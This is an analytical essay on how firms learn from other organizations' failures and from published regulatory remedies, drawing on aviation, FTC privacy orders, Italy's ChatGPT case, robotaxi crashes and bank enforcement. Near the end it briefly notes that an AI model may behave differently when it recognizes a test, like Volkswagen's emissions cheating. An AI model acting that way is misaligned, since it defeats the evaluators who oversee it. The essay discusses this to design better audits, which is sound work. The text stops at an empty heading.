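Organizations often investigate disasters and overlook near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam at launch. The flight succeeded, and NASA did little about the foam. A few months later foam broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed, and its seven crew members died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. The comparison comes from *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), a University of Colorado Denver press release about a study of rocket launches.

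*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) estimated how an organization's record of successes and failures affected its chance of failing again. It covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Experience of failure made later failures less likely, and organizations learned more from large failures than from small ones. Experience of success had no measurable effect. The paper also reports strong evidence that organizations learned from other organizations' failures as well as their own (quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1*, 2012).

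Organizations also retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure a year later, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. The 34% figure means little, because they seem to have learned almost nothing from successes.

The cause matters as well as the size of the failure. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied they were:

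variety = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of an accident's causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores about 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores about 1.10.

Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. An increase in variety of one standard deviation went with about 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, where the average was 4.07. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that a single obvious cause makes it easy to blame the pilot and stop looking. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year, one after a pilot took off without de-icing the plane and the other after mechanics forgot to put the drive covers back on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realized that its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried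 both the pilot and the mechanics.

An enforcement outcome that blames one careless employee would probably teach other companies less than one that explains why the employee was in a hurry. But Haunschild and Sullivan provide only weak evidence that airlines learned from each other. The largest carriers seemed to benefit from the industry's experience, measured as the total miles flown by all airlines. That total rises every year, as aircraft improve and rules get stricter, so the result doesn't show that any airline learned from a competitor's crash.

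The usual statistical method can also detect learning where there is none. It compares each outcome with the running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this method on random data in which, by design, nobody learned anything. Each simulated organization made 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. The method produced statistically significant "learning" far more often than the 5% of cases that chance should allow.

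The attempts between an organization's third failure and its fourth are, by definition, a run of successes that ends in a failure. Because the failure always comes after the successes, success appears to make failure more likely, and past failures then appear to help. Using a method designed to avoid this problem, the researchers found no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplant surgery.

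*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline and launch studies among those that used similar models, but it doesn't reanalyze their data. The launch study looks more likely to be affected by the artificial pattern, because it relied on running totals. The airline study's main result concerns the variety of causes over the previous three years, not the total number of accidents. Counts of other organizations' failures don't create that pattern, but they grow over time, as do other things that make an industry safer.

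### Reading the remedy

In US privacy law, companies mostly have to learn from settlements, which bind only the company that signs. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that FTC settlements work much like case law. The agency had brought about 170 privacy cases since the late 1990s, and nearly all had settled. With hardly any court rulings to read, privacy lawyers studied the complaints to see what the agency objected to and the orders to see what it demanded. Solove and Hartzog found the agency fairly consistent from case to case. In their account, it began by holding companies to their own privacy policies and gradually developed minimum standards that applied whatever a company had promised.

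Justin Hurwitz objected in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that settlements are not reliable in the way case law is, because no judge has tested both sides' arguments. Readers also see many security programs that the FTC considered inadequate and very few that it examined and accepted. The FTC has tried to help by summarizing its cases. Its 2015 guide *Start with Security* drew ten lessons from more than 50 data security cases, and a follow-up series in 2017 also used investigations closed without action.

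Some companies read the cases. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers, who described the FTC as an important influence on their work. The officers also credited state laws that make companies tell customers about data breaches. News of a breach at another company helped them get attention and money from their own executives.

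Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed people whom others in the field considered leaders, and who probably follow FTC cases more closely than their typical peers. The interviews are good evidence that news of enforcement reaches some companies, but they can't show how often a company then changed its product or whether it adopted a remedy from a particular order.

### When a remedy is too vague

The outcome of the FTC's case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, depended on how specific a remedy has to be. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered the company to set up a "comprehensive" and "reasonably designed" security program. The agency had used similar language in settlements for years, but LabMD refused to settle and went to court.

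In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but held that the order was too vague to enforce. The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of leaving out some security measure. LabMD's expert would reply that a reasonable security program didn't need that measure, and nothing in the order would help a court decide who was right.

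A competitor trying to copy the order would have had the same difficulty. It could have learned from the complaint to keep file-sharing software off office computers, but the order set no standard more specific than reasonableness.

The FTC then made its orders more specific. In a January 2020 blog post, Andrew Smith, who ran its consumer protection bureau, cited the LabMD ruling as one reason for the changes. Orders from 2019 required safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, software patching and encryption. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, and a senior executive had to certify compliance every year.

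These orders are much easier to copy. But security specialists had recommended encryption and patching long before 2019, so a competitor that encrypts its data today may not have learned that from an FTC order.

Bamberger and Mulligan saw an advantage in vague standards. Without a fixed list to work through, privacy officers had to keep asking what customers would expect, which gave them more influence inside the company. Companies can follow a specific order more easily, but also with less thought. That is less of a problem for encryption, which works even if the company doesn't understand the case behind it, than for a new kind of AI failure.

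### Judging a lesson relevant and acting on it

Companies are quick to decide that another organization's failure has nothing to do with them. NASA's centers often took part in investigations with the Air Force but regarded one another as competitors. If one center drew lessons from a mishap, the others would almost certainly dismiss them as irrelevant, according to The Space Review.

Banks seem to learn more from nearby failures. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) examined how the troubles of US banks and thrifts (savings institutions) affected the survival of other banks. Local cases improved survival more than distant ones, probably because bankers could find out more about them and faced similar conditions.

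Kim and Miner also found that banks gained more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures. This is probably because a failed bank disappears, while one that recovers shows its peers both the mistake and a remedy that worked. But banks gained no more from thrifts' near-failures than from thrifts' failures. Survival is also a rough measure of learning, since a bank may do better just by gaining customers from a struggling competitor nearby.

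If the same is true of technology companies, regulators should publish whether a remedy worked, which they seldom do.

People may sometimes learn more from others' failures than from their own. A 2013 study of heart surgeons by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino found that surgeons improved after their colleagues' failed operations, but not after their own. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck and their colleagues' failures on mistakes. This study also used running totals, so the same statistical objection applies.

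Firms may fail to act on even a relevant and specific lesson from another firm. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on the Concorde, a rare aircraft that Air France also flew. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that investigators of the 2000 crash of an Air France Concorde found that the airline had never made the changes.

Regulators and investigators can help firms learn from each other's failures. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, studied US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. A railroad could learn by analyzing its own accidents, imitating how other railroads responded to theirs, following an investigator's recommendations, or obeying new rules based on patterns across many accidents. Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but mainly through recommendations and rules. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is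 an Island*, similarly found that between 1981 and 2011, how fast large airlines around the world learned from failure depended partly on how strong and active their monitoring bodies were.

The railroad evidence suggests that companies more often improve because someone with authority has read a published case and told them all what to do. This seriously challenges the idea that companies will read the case and fix the problem themselves.

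### Italy's requirements for ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published one of the clearest lists of remedies for an AI product. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. On April 11 the Garante listed what the company had to do, mostly by the end of the month, to bring the service back. OpenAI restored access on April 28.

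The table shows what happened to each requirement at OpenAI and three other chatbot companies.

| What Italy required | OpenAI | Google (Bard, later Gemini) | Replika | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear notice on how it uses people's data, including non-users' | Published one | Published one | Italy found its notice inadequate | South Korea found its notice inadequate |
| Consent or "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest | Claims legitimate interest | Italy found it had not identified a proper basis for its processing | Italy asked and found the reply insufficient |
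| A way to correct or delete false statements about a person | Offered deletion and said correction was not technically possible | Accepts correction requests | No known finding | No known finding |
| A way to object to training, including for non-users | Added online forms | Added a user setting and a request form | Italy opened a separate inquiry into training | Had no opt-out for users until South Korea examined it |
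| An age check, with a stronger system to follow | Added an age declaration | Limited Bard to adults at launch | Italy found its check inadequate in 2023 and again in 2025 | Added one while South Korea was examining it |
| A publicity campaign in the Italian media | Ran a campaign that Italy later found inadequate | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Google launched Bard in the EU in July 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, with most of the measures Italy had required of OpenAI. This doesn't show that Google copied them, because the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already required nearly all of them. Every company the GDPR covers must explain how it uses personal data, have a legal basis for doing so, and deal with requests to correct or delete data. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must also let people object.

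Google also heard from a regulator directly. It postponed Bard's EU launch, planned for June 2023, after Ireland's DPC said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. When Bard launched there, the DPC said Google had made changes, particularly to its explanations and user controls. By then, European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. So the Italian list may well have influenced Bard, but probably through the regulators as much as through Google's own reading of the case, which is close to what happened on the railroads.

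The evidence of copying would be stronger if a company adopted a measure that the law didn't plainly require, without any regulator asking. The publicity campaign is the only item on the list that clearly goes beyond the general rules, and there is no sign that Google, Replika or DeepSeek ran one.

Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka, is of limited use as a comparison. The Garante blocked it on February 2, 2023, partly because it had no real age check. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, but mostly for how the service worked on the day of the block, two months before the ChatGPT list existed. Only the finding that the age check was still inadequate in 2025 shows a failure to learn, and Luka had received that warning directly, not through another firm's case.

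DeepSeek is the clearest example of a firm that didn't copy the remedies imposed on another. The Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, almost two years after Italy published its list. According to South Korea's privacy regulator, the chatbot didn't let users opt out of having their input used for training and had no procedure for checking children's ages. DeepSeek added both while the regulator was examining it. Meanwhile, it told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, which would have made the list irrelevant whether or not anyone at the company had read it. The Garante rejected this and blocked the service.

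In December 2024, after ChatGPT's return, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis and had explained its use of personal data poorly. OpenAI had also lacked an age check and failed to report a March 2023 data breach to the Garante, the regulator found. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month publicity campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

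The annulment cancelled the fine but did not undo the changes OpenAI had made three years earlier. Competitors now have less reason to fear a similar fine. Their engineers can still use the list of changes but, as with the Rytr order, can't be sure how much of it the law requires.

### What other robotaxi companies could learn from Cruise

Few technology failures have produced as much public information as the October 2023 Cruise crash. The information came out in stages, and the first dispute was over how much of the crash video Cruise had shown regulators. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, alleging that the company had shown it footage that ended before the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

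Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but internet problems sometimes interrupted or obscured it. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The lawyers found no proof that they had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

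The report also included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so its software made it pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise had already recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023 so that they would stay put in similar crashes. Cruise told NHTSA that, without the change, a crash like this might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

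Within four months, other robotaxi companies therefore had a description of the failure, its cause and a remedy. They almost certainly read about it, because the crash was the biggest news in their industry and their cars also have to decide what to do after a collision.

The remedy is hard to copy because each company has to work out when its own cars should remain stopped after a collision, and the recall notice described Cruise's solution only in general terms. A car that always stops can block traffic or a fire engine, and San Francisco officials had already complained about stalled robotaxis. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so competitors never saw how well Cruise's solution worked over millions of miles.

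A crash in May 2025 suggests that the lesson hadn't fully spread. In San Francisco, an electric scooter rider hit a robotaxi run by Amazon-owned Zoox and fell to the ground beside it. The car then started moving again and completed its turn, without touching the rider again. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles to make them less likely to move after a collision when a vulnerable person might be nearby.

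Nineteen months after the Cruise crash, a Zoox car moved off after a collision without making sure that the person involved was out of danger. This doesn't prove that Zoox had ignored the Cruise case, since its engineers may have tested for a person under the car but not for one lying next to it. Zoox seems to have learned more from the case about candor, since it publicly described the car's movement after the collision within weeks.

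Beyond this, there is little public evidence that other companies changed anything because of what happened to Cruise. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has published more crash data since then, but it was already publishing safety data before the crash. Any company may have added a Cruise-like crash to its simulations, but outsiders wouldn't know unless the company told them or the change failed.

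### Crash reports with the story removed

NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, which Cruise violated, gives companies a steady supply of information about each other. NHTSA publishes data from the reports, including the date, place, speed and injuries. The most useful part is the narrative, a short account of what happened. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold three things as confidential business information: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for.

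Companies differ in how they use the option to redact crash narratives. Waymo generally leaves its narratives readable, but in the data that NHTSA published into early 2026, Tesla had blanked out the narratives for its robotaxi crashes in Austin, where it launched the service in June 2025. A competitor could see that a Tesla had hit a fixed object at low speed, but not what maneuver the car had been making.

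NHTSA revised the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they can still keep the narratives confidential. The extra time could produce better first accounts, but Cruise left the dragging out of its ten-day update as well, so its problem was not a lack of time.

Even a readable crash narrative usually describes what the car did, not why. Recall notices more often give the cause, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and the fix, and NHTSA publishes the filing. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backward at an angle. Waymo explained in its recall notice that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. With that description, an engineer at another company could recreate the situation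 in a simulator the same day.

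## Published remedies that change paperwork and not practice

Critics of published remedies argue that regulators can reward only what they can observe. A regulator can easily see that a company has a policy, a training program and a clean audit, but it often can't see whether the product is safe. It therefore orders policies and audits, and companies that copy the published remedy copy the paperwork. If the critics are right, publishing more orders will mostly spread symbolic compliance, and faster among companies that pay attention to each other.

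The argument fails where outsiders can observe the harm directly. Anyone can count the cookies on a website, and the European Commission could test X's ad repository in a browser. The argument is more convincing when the conduct happens inside the company, such as handling data or choosing whom to promote.

### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument most fully, by studying how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination at work but didn't define it or explain how to prevent it. Human resources staff and company lawyers filled the gap with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures, training and diversity offices. In Edelman's account, they aimed mainly to reduce the risk of lawsuits, and judges gradually came to treat these measures as evidence of obeying the law. Edelman called this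 "legal endogeneity", because the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what it requires.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes how judges come to defer to employers' grievance procedures. They first mention that an employer has one, then treat it as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and finally accept its existence as proof that the employer didn't. *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, an earlier case study of these procedures, points out that once courts give employers credit for having a procedure, adopting one makes business sense even if it began as a gesture.

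*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) provides the main statistical evidence, based on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over that period. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on something about the organization that nobody could observe. This supports the critics' starting point quite directly, at least for judges.

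However, court opinions can't show whether the employers were discriminating or their procedures helped. A 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly measured the effects of such procedures at 708 US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the problem did the most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did the least. So creating a new position is not always merely symbolic, and a regulator that orders a company to appoint someone may achieve more than one that orders it to train everyone.

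### Privacy professionals

Waldman argues that the same thing is happening in privacy law. The law's central terms are vague, so lawyers, privacy officers and software vendors decide what those terms mean in practice, and many of them think mainly about protecting the company. Of 13 compliance professionals Waldman interviewed about this, 11 agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us."

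Vendors sell products that generate compliance records. Professionals also exchange checklists and templates at conferences, which helps explain why privacy departments at different companies look alike. Companies probably copy each other more through vendors and conferences than through published orders. A company can adopt a rival's paperwork this way without knowing that an enforcement case inspired it.

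Regulators have accepted some of these symbols. In a case against the online retailer Toysmart, the FTC noted that the company held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an outside certifier. The FTC later sued TRUSTe for failing to carry out the yearly checks it had promised.

Waldman later expanded the research into a book, *Industry Unbound*, based on 125 interviews over four years. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the book in Jotwell, says it describes companies that hire sincere privacy advocates and then confine them to narrow tasks, such as finding new places to use encryption. The book also disputes some of Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions.

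The two research projects may both be right, since Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading officers, who can have influence that most of their peers lack. Neither project measured whether customers' data was safer. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Daniel Solove, who likened FTC settlements to case law, accepts that privacy compliance has serious flaws but thinks many corporate programs are generally good. Waldman concedes that in 2020 it was too early to know how far courts and regulators would defer to paperwork in privacy cases.

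### The Facebook assessments

The FTC's orders against Facebook are a well-known test of whether required paperwork changes a company's practices. In 2011, the agency alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The 2012 order prohibited such deception and required Facebook to get consent before sharing data beyond a user's privacy settings. It also required a "comprehensive privacy program" and 20 years of outside assessments.

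The comprehensive program was a standard term in FTC settlements. The FTC's 2002 case against Eli Lilly, which had exposed the email addresses of people taking Prozac, set a framework that later cases copied, according to *Technical safeguards in FTC settlements*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Because the orders were similar, a company that read ten of them may have learned little more about what to do than if it had read one.

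David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Google and Facebook kept the promises in their privacy policies. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the redacted assessments in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). Google's assessor had checked seven vague points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The public version of the first Google assessment was 22 pages and covered all of the company's products together.

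Google and Facebook had both chosen attestations, reviews in which management asserts that it has certain controls and the assessor gives an opinion on that assertion. PwC, Facebook's assessor, based its favorable opinion for the two years to February 2017 on "the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

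Gray cites a security specialist who compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. In another specialist's example, an assessor might check only whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a real test would be to try opening an account with a weak one.

The app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal collected data in 2014, during the two-year assessment period before the one covered by PwC's 2017 report. But Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) points out that Facebook learned in late 2015 that the app's developer had sold the data. PwC therefore gave a clean opinion for a period in which Facebook had discovered a very large failure and told neither the public nor most of the people affected.

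### Publicity, wording or verification

Publishing the 2012 order had little to do with the Facebook failure. Publicity even helped somewhat, because critics found the weakness in the assessments from redacted copies. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, published a critique of the FTC's assessments in 2016, two years before the scandal. The redactions made the critics' work harder, but the FTC had the full reports and didn't act on them.

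The order's vague wording was a bigger problem. Gray argues that it did not clearly require Facebook to protect privacy reasonably, only to have a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, Facebook's management could also write the criteria for its own assessment, whereas a true audit would have used criteria set in advance.

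Weak verification was probably the main problem. The order's consent rule was fairly specific and concerned actual practice, but an assessor who started from management's account was unlikely to discover violations. Gray notes that FTC privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or didn't properly disclose, which is what management's assertions leave out. The FTC could have demanded the supporting documents and done its own checks.

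Facebook's 2019 settlement supports this diagnosis. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. Hoofnagle had written that fines against dominant platforms would have to reach nine figures to change anything, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, and this fine exceeded that threshold. The new order required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. It also prohibited the assessor from relying mainly on management's assertions and required independent sampling and testing.

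Protiviti, the new assessor, found "gaps and weaknesses" even though its assessment was no more public than earlier ones. Waldman had expected little from the new assessments because Facebook would still supply the documents. Better verification may not explain the whole difference from earlier assessments, because the order's terms had also become more specific and Protiviti was examining a new program in its first months.

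Better verification exposed problems at Facebook but did not settle what the company had to do about them. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the 2020 order. It proposed to bar Meta from making money from minors' data, and to bar it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program fully complied. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* infers that many of the allegations, which the FTC had heavily redacted, came from Protiviti's first report.

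Meta disputes the allegations and the FTC's authority to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reported that an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025. In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that a federal court, not the FTC, controls the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

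In September 2026, the jury in a New Mexico state lawsuit found that Facebook had willfully lied in public statements on 26 occasions. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that the lies included statements about data privacy and about Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That investigation was supposed to reassure the public. Meta plans to appeal the resulting $25 billion penalty (Compton, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*).

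### Remedies that outsiders can check

A company can satisfy a documentary remedy by producing a record, such as a policy, a risk assessment or a certificate. A checkable remedy requires a result that someone outside the company can test without relying on the company's account. Many remedies combine the two. The order against Rite Aid, for example, required realistic tests but left the company to run them and keep the results.

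Recalls are some of the best evidence that a remedy aimed at the product can reduce harm. Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% increase in the recall rate of a car model reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect is modest, partly because many owners never bring their cars in for repair. A software company can update a hosted product for every user at once, so a similar remedy could work faster.

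Outside monitoring also seems to help when the problem is how people behave. In a 2020 study of US police departments, Li Sian Goh found that federal reform agreements overseen by a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer police killings. The Justice Department doesn't choose departments at random, and policing differs greatly from software. But Goh counted deaths rather than policies, and privacy enforcement mostly lacks that kind of evidence.

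Studies that measure a company's security before and after an FTC order are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from health care. Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson found in 2014 that organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the investments helped less when outside pressure had prompted them. This fits the critics' argument fairly well, since a hospital that buys security to satisfy a regulator may care less about whether it works.

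Outsiders usually can't verify that a company has deleted data, because they can't prove that no copy remains. Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the harvested data and accepted a written certification that it had, but journalists reported in 2018 that copies still existed. The FTC later ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but outsiders can't confirm that deletion either. They can more easily check that a company has withdrawn a feature.

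The FTC has occasionally ordered something closer to a real test. In 2017 it accused Upromise, a college savings service, of violating an earlier order about a browser toolbar that collected users' data. It alleged that the company's disclosures were easy to miss and its outside assessments too narrow. The new order required an independent specialist in website design to certify that the disclosures were clear and prominent, which competitors could also judge by looking at the same screens.

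Cohen and colleagues want Congress to give agencies explicit power to order redesigns. They base their proposal on product recall laws. The company would first suggest its own fix, which the agency could reject. If the company had no acceptable alternative, the agency could remove the product from the market. They also propose "diff maps", records of the differences between what a company's policies say and what its engineers build. They admit that some companies would treat the maps as a formality, so they would make an inaccurate map a violation in itself.

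### Whether AI developers follow their own frameworks

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. As with the Facebook program, the company writes its own standard. These frameworks are more specific than most privacy programs, but they still leave the company a lot of room to interpret them.

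Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice for each criterion from across the 12 would have scored 52%. Developers could therefore have scored much higher by copying each other's published documents, and had not done so. But the grades measure what the companies wrote, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its practice.

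Research on whether developers keep their promises has a similar limitation. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, which overlap with the frameworks. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. The researchers used public disclosures, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would have scored low.

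Outsiders have mostly caught developers breaking promises that involve a date or a published text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later, although it had promised to report on significant new models. Google called the March release experimental. Anyone could compare the two dates, but the delay didn't show whether Google had tested the model properly.

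A developer can also change its standard before having to meet it. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its stricter security rules to exclude some attacks by insiders, about a week before it released its first model under those rules. Anthropic published the amendment, so outsiders could see the change, but they still couldn't check whether the company's defenses would stop the attacks the rules still covered.

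In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This could have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capabilities as high, the framework required safeguards against the model escaping human control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It judged that this model could not. As in the LabMD case, the dispute was over what a vague document required.

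### What a checkable AI remedy would look like

Suppose a regulator finds that a chatbot too often gives dangerous advice. It could order the developer to publish a policy on dangerous advice, which the developer could do in an afternoon. Or the regulator could set a maximum failure rate and have an outside laboratory test the version the public uses, with questions the developer hasn't seen.

The number of questions depends on how rare the failure has to be. If a model fails with probability p on each question, the chance that it passes n independent questions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule for a test without any failures:

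highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A laboratory that asks 1,000 questions and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would need to ask about 30,000 questions without a failure. Both figures hold only if the questions resemble what people really ask, which is harder to achieve than asking many questions.

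The same approach works for some other remedies, though not equally well. The examples below are illustrations, not terms from actual orders.

| Problem | Remedy a developer could meet on paper | Remedy an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | Publish a policy on dangerous requests | Stay below a set failure rate on a laboratory's hidden questions |
| Rushed release | Promise to test models before launch | Give a named tester access 30 days before launch, and let it publish what it was able to test |
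| Poor security for model weights | Adopt a security standard | Let an outside team try to steal a decoy file, and publish whether it succeeded |
| Unsafe feature | Write a risk assessment | Withdraw the feature until it passes an agreed test |

Companies can also cheat on remedies that can be checked. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and university researchers helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, even if its developer never intended this. The laboratory would therefore need to make its questions look like ordinary use, test again after every major update, and compare the results with real incidents.

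A regulator could publish the method, the limit and the result while keeping the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. A competitor could then write its own questions, run the same kind of test and find out before anyone was hurt whether its model had the problem.

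## How publicity changes regulators and the firms they investigate

When a regulator has to publish its cases, outsiders can judge its work as well as the conduct of the companies it investigates, and those companies have more reason to be careful about what they write down. The best evidence on regulators comes from US banking, where a 1989 law made secret enforcement orders public.

### Bank orders before and after 1989

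US bank regulators have issued enforcement orders since 1966, for example to make a bank raise more capital. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing its orders. Banks warned that this would cause runs, only 57 of 768 comment letters supported the idea, and the proposal stalled. Many savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, then failed. Congress responded in August 1989 with a law that, among other things, required regulators to publish their final orders.

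Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, compared commercial banks that received orders before and after the change. Their freedom-of-information requests for the secret orders had failed, but the 1989 law also made regulators publish a notice whenever they ended an order. For example, if a regulator had secretly issued an order in 1987 and lifted it in 1990, the 1990 notice gave the bank's name, the type of order and the original date. The researchers found 193 such notices in a commercial database.

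This method misses every secret order that ended before August 1989. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the problem by going back only to 1985, because orders typically took two to four years to resolve. They later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 they found in the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

Once orders were public, regulators issued more of them. In the 2019 draft, a bank with no previous order was about five times as likely to receive one in a given quarter as a bank in similar financial condition had been when orders were secret. This estimate probably overstates the change, because the orders missing from the sample are all secret ones. Regulators also stepped in sooner, after smaller falls in a bank's capital.

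Bank regulators relied more on figures that anyone could look up after their enforcement orders became public in 1989. Under secrecy, a bank's capital ratio, which measures its cushion against losses, made almost no difference to whether it received an order. A bank at the 75th percentile for capital ratio was 0.98 times as likely to receive one as a bank at the 25th. After 1989, it was 0.55 times as likely. Regulators can defend a decision more easily if it rests on a published number, but they may pay less attention to problems that only an examiner inside the bank would notice.

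The orders became 46% longer, and readers needed another 5.5 years of education to understand them. They also contained more boilerplate, so the longer orders weren't necessarily more informative.

### The savings and loan crisis as a rival explanation

The 1989 law made orders public, but it also raised penalties and gave regulators more power and resources, at a time when many lenders were in trouble. Any of these changes could have led to more orders even if the orders had stayed secret.

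To deal with this, Kleymenova and Tomy accounted for each bank's size, capital, bad loans and profits. They also replaced the years just after 1989 with a calmer period, from 1994 to mid-1998, and got similar results. The difference between the secret and public periods remained when they accounted for each bank's distance from its regulator's field office and how lenient the state's regulators were. In later versions they tested whether competition from savings and loan associations could explain the results, and concluded that it couldn't.

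Kleymenova and Tomy's most persuasive evidence comes from newspapers. After 1989, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per person, and they acted 31% faster there. A crisis or a bigger budget should have increased enforcement in counties with few newspapers too. But counties with many newspapers may differ in other ways, and the researchers acknowledged in 2019 that they couldn't completely rule out the effect of extra resources. *Observing Enforcement* (2021) describes the changes as "associated with" disclosure, which seems about right.

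### Deposits and bank failures

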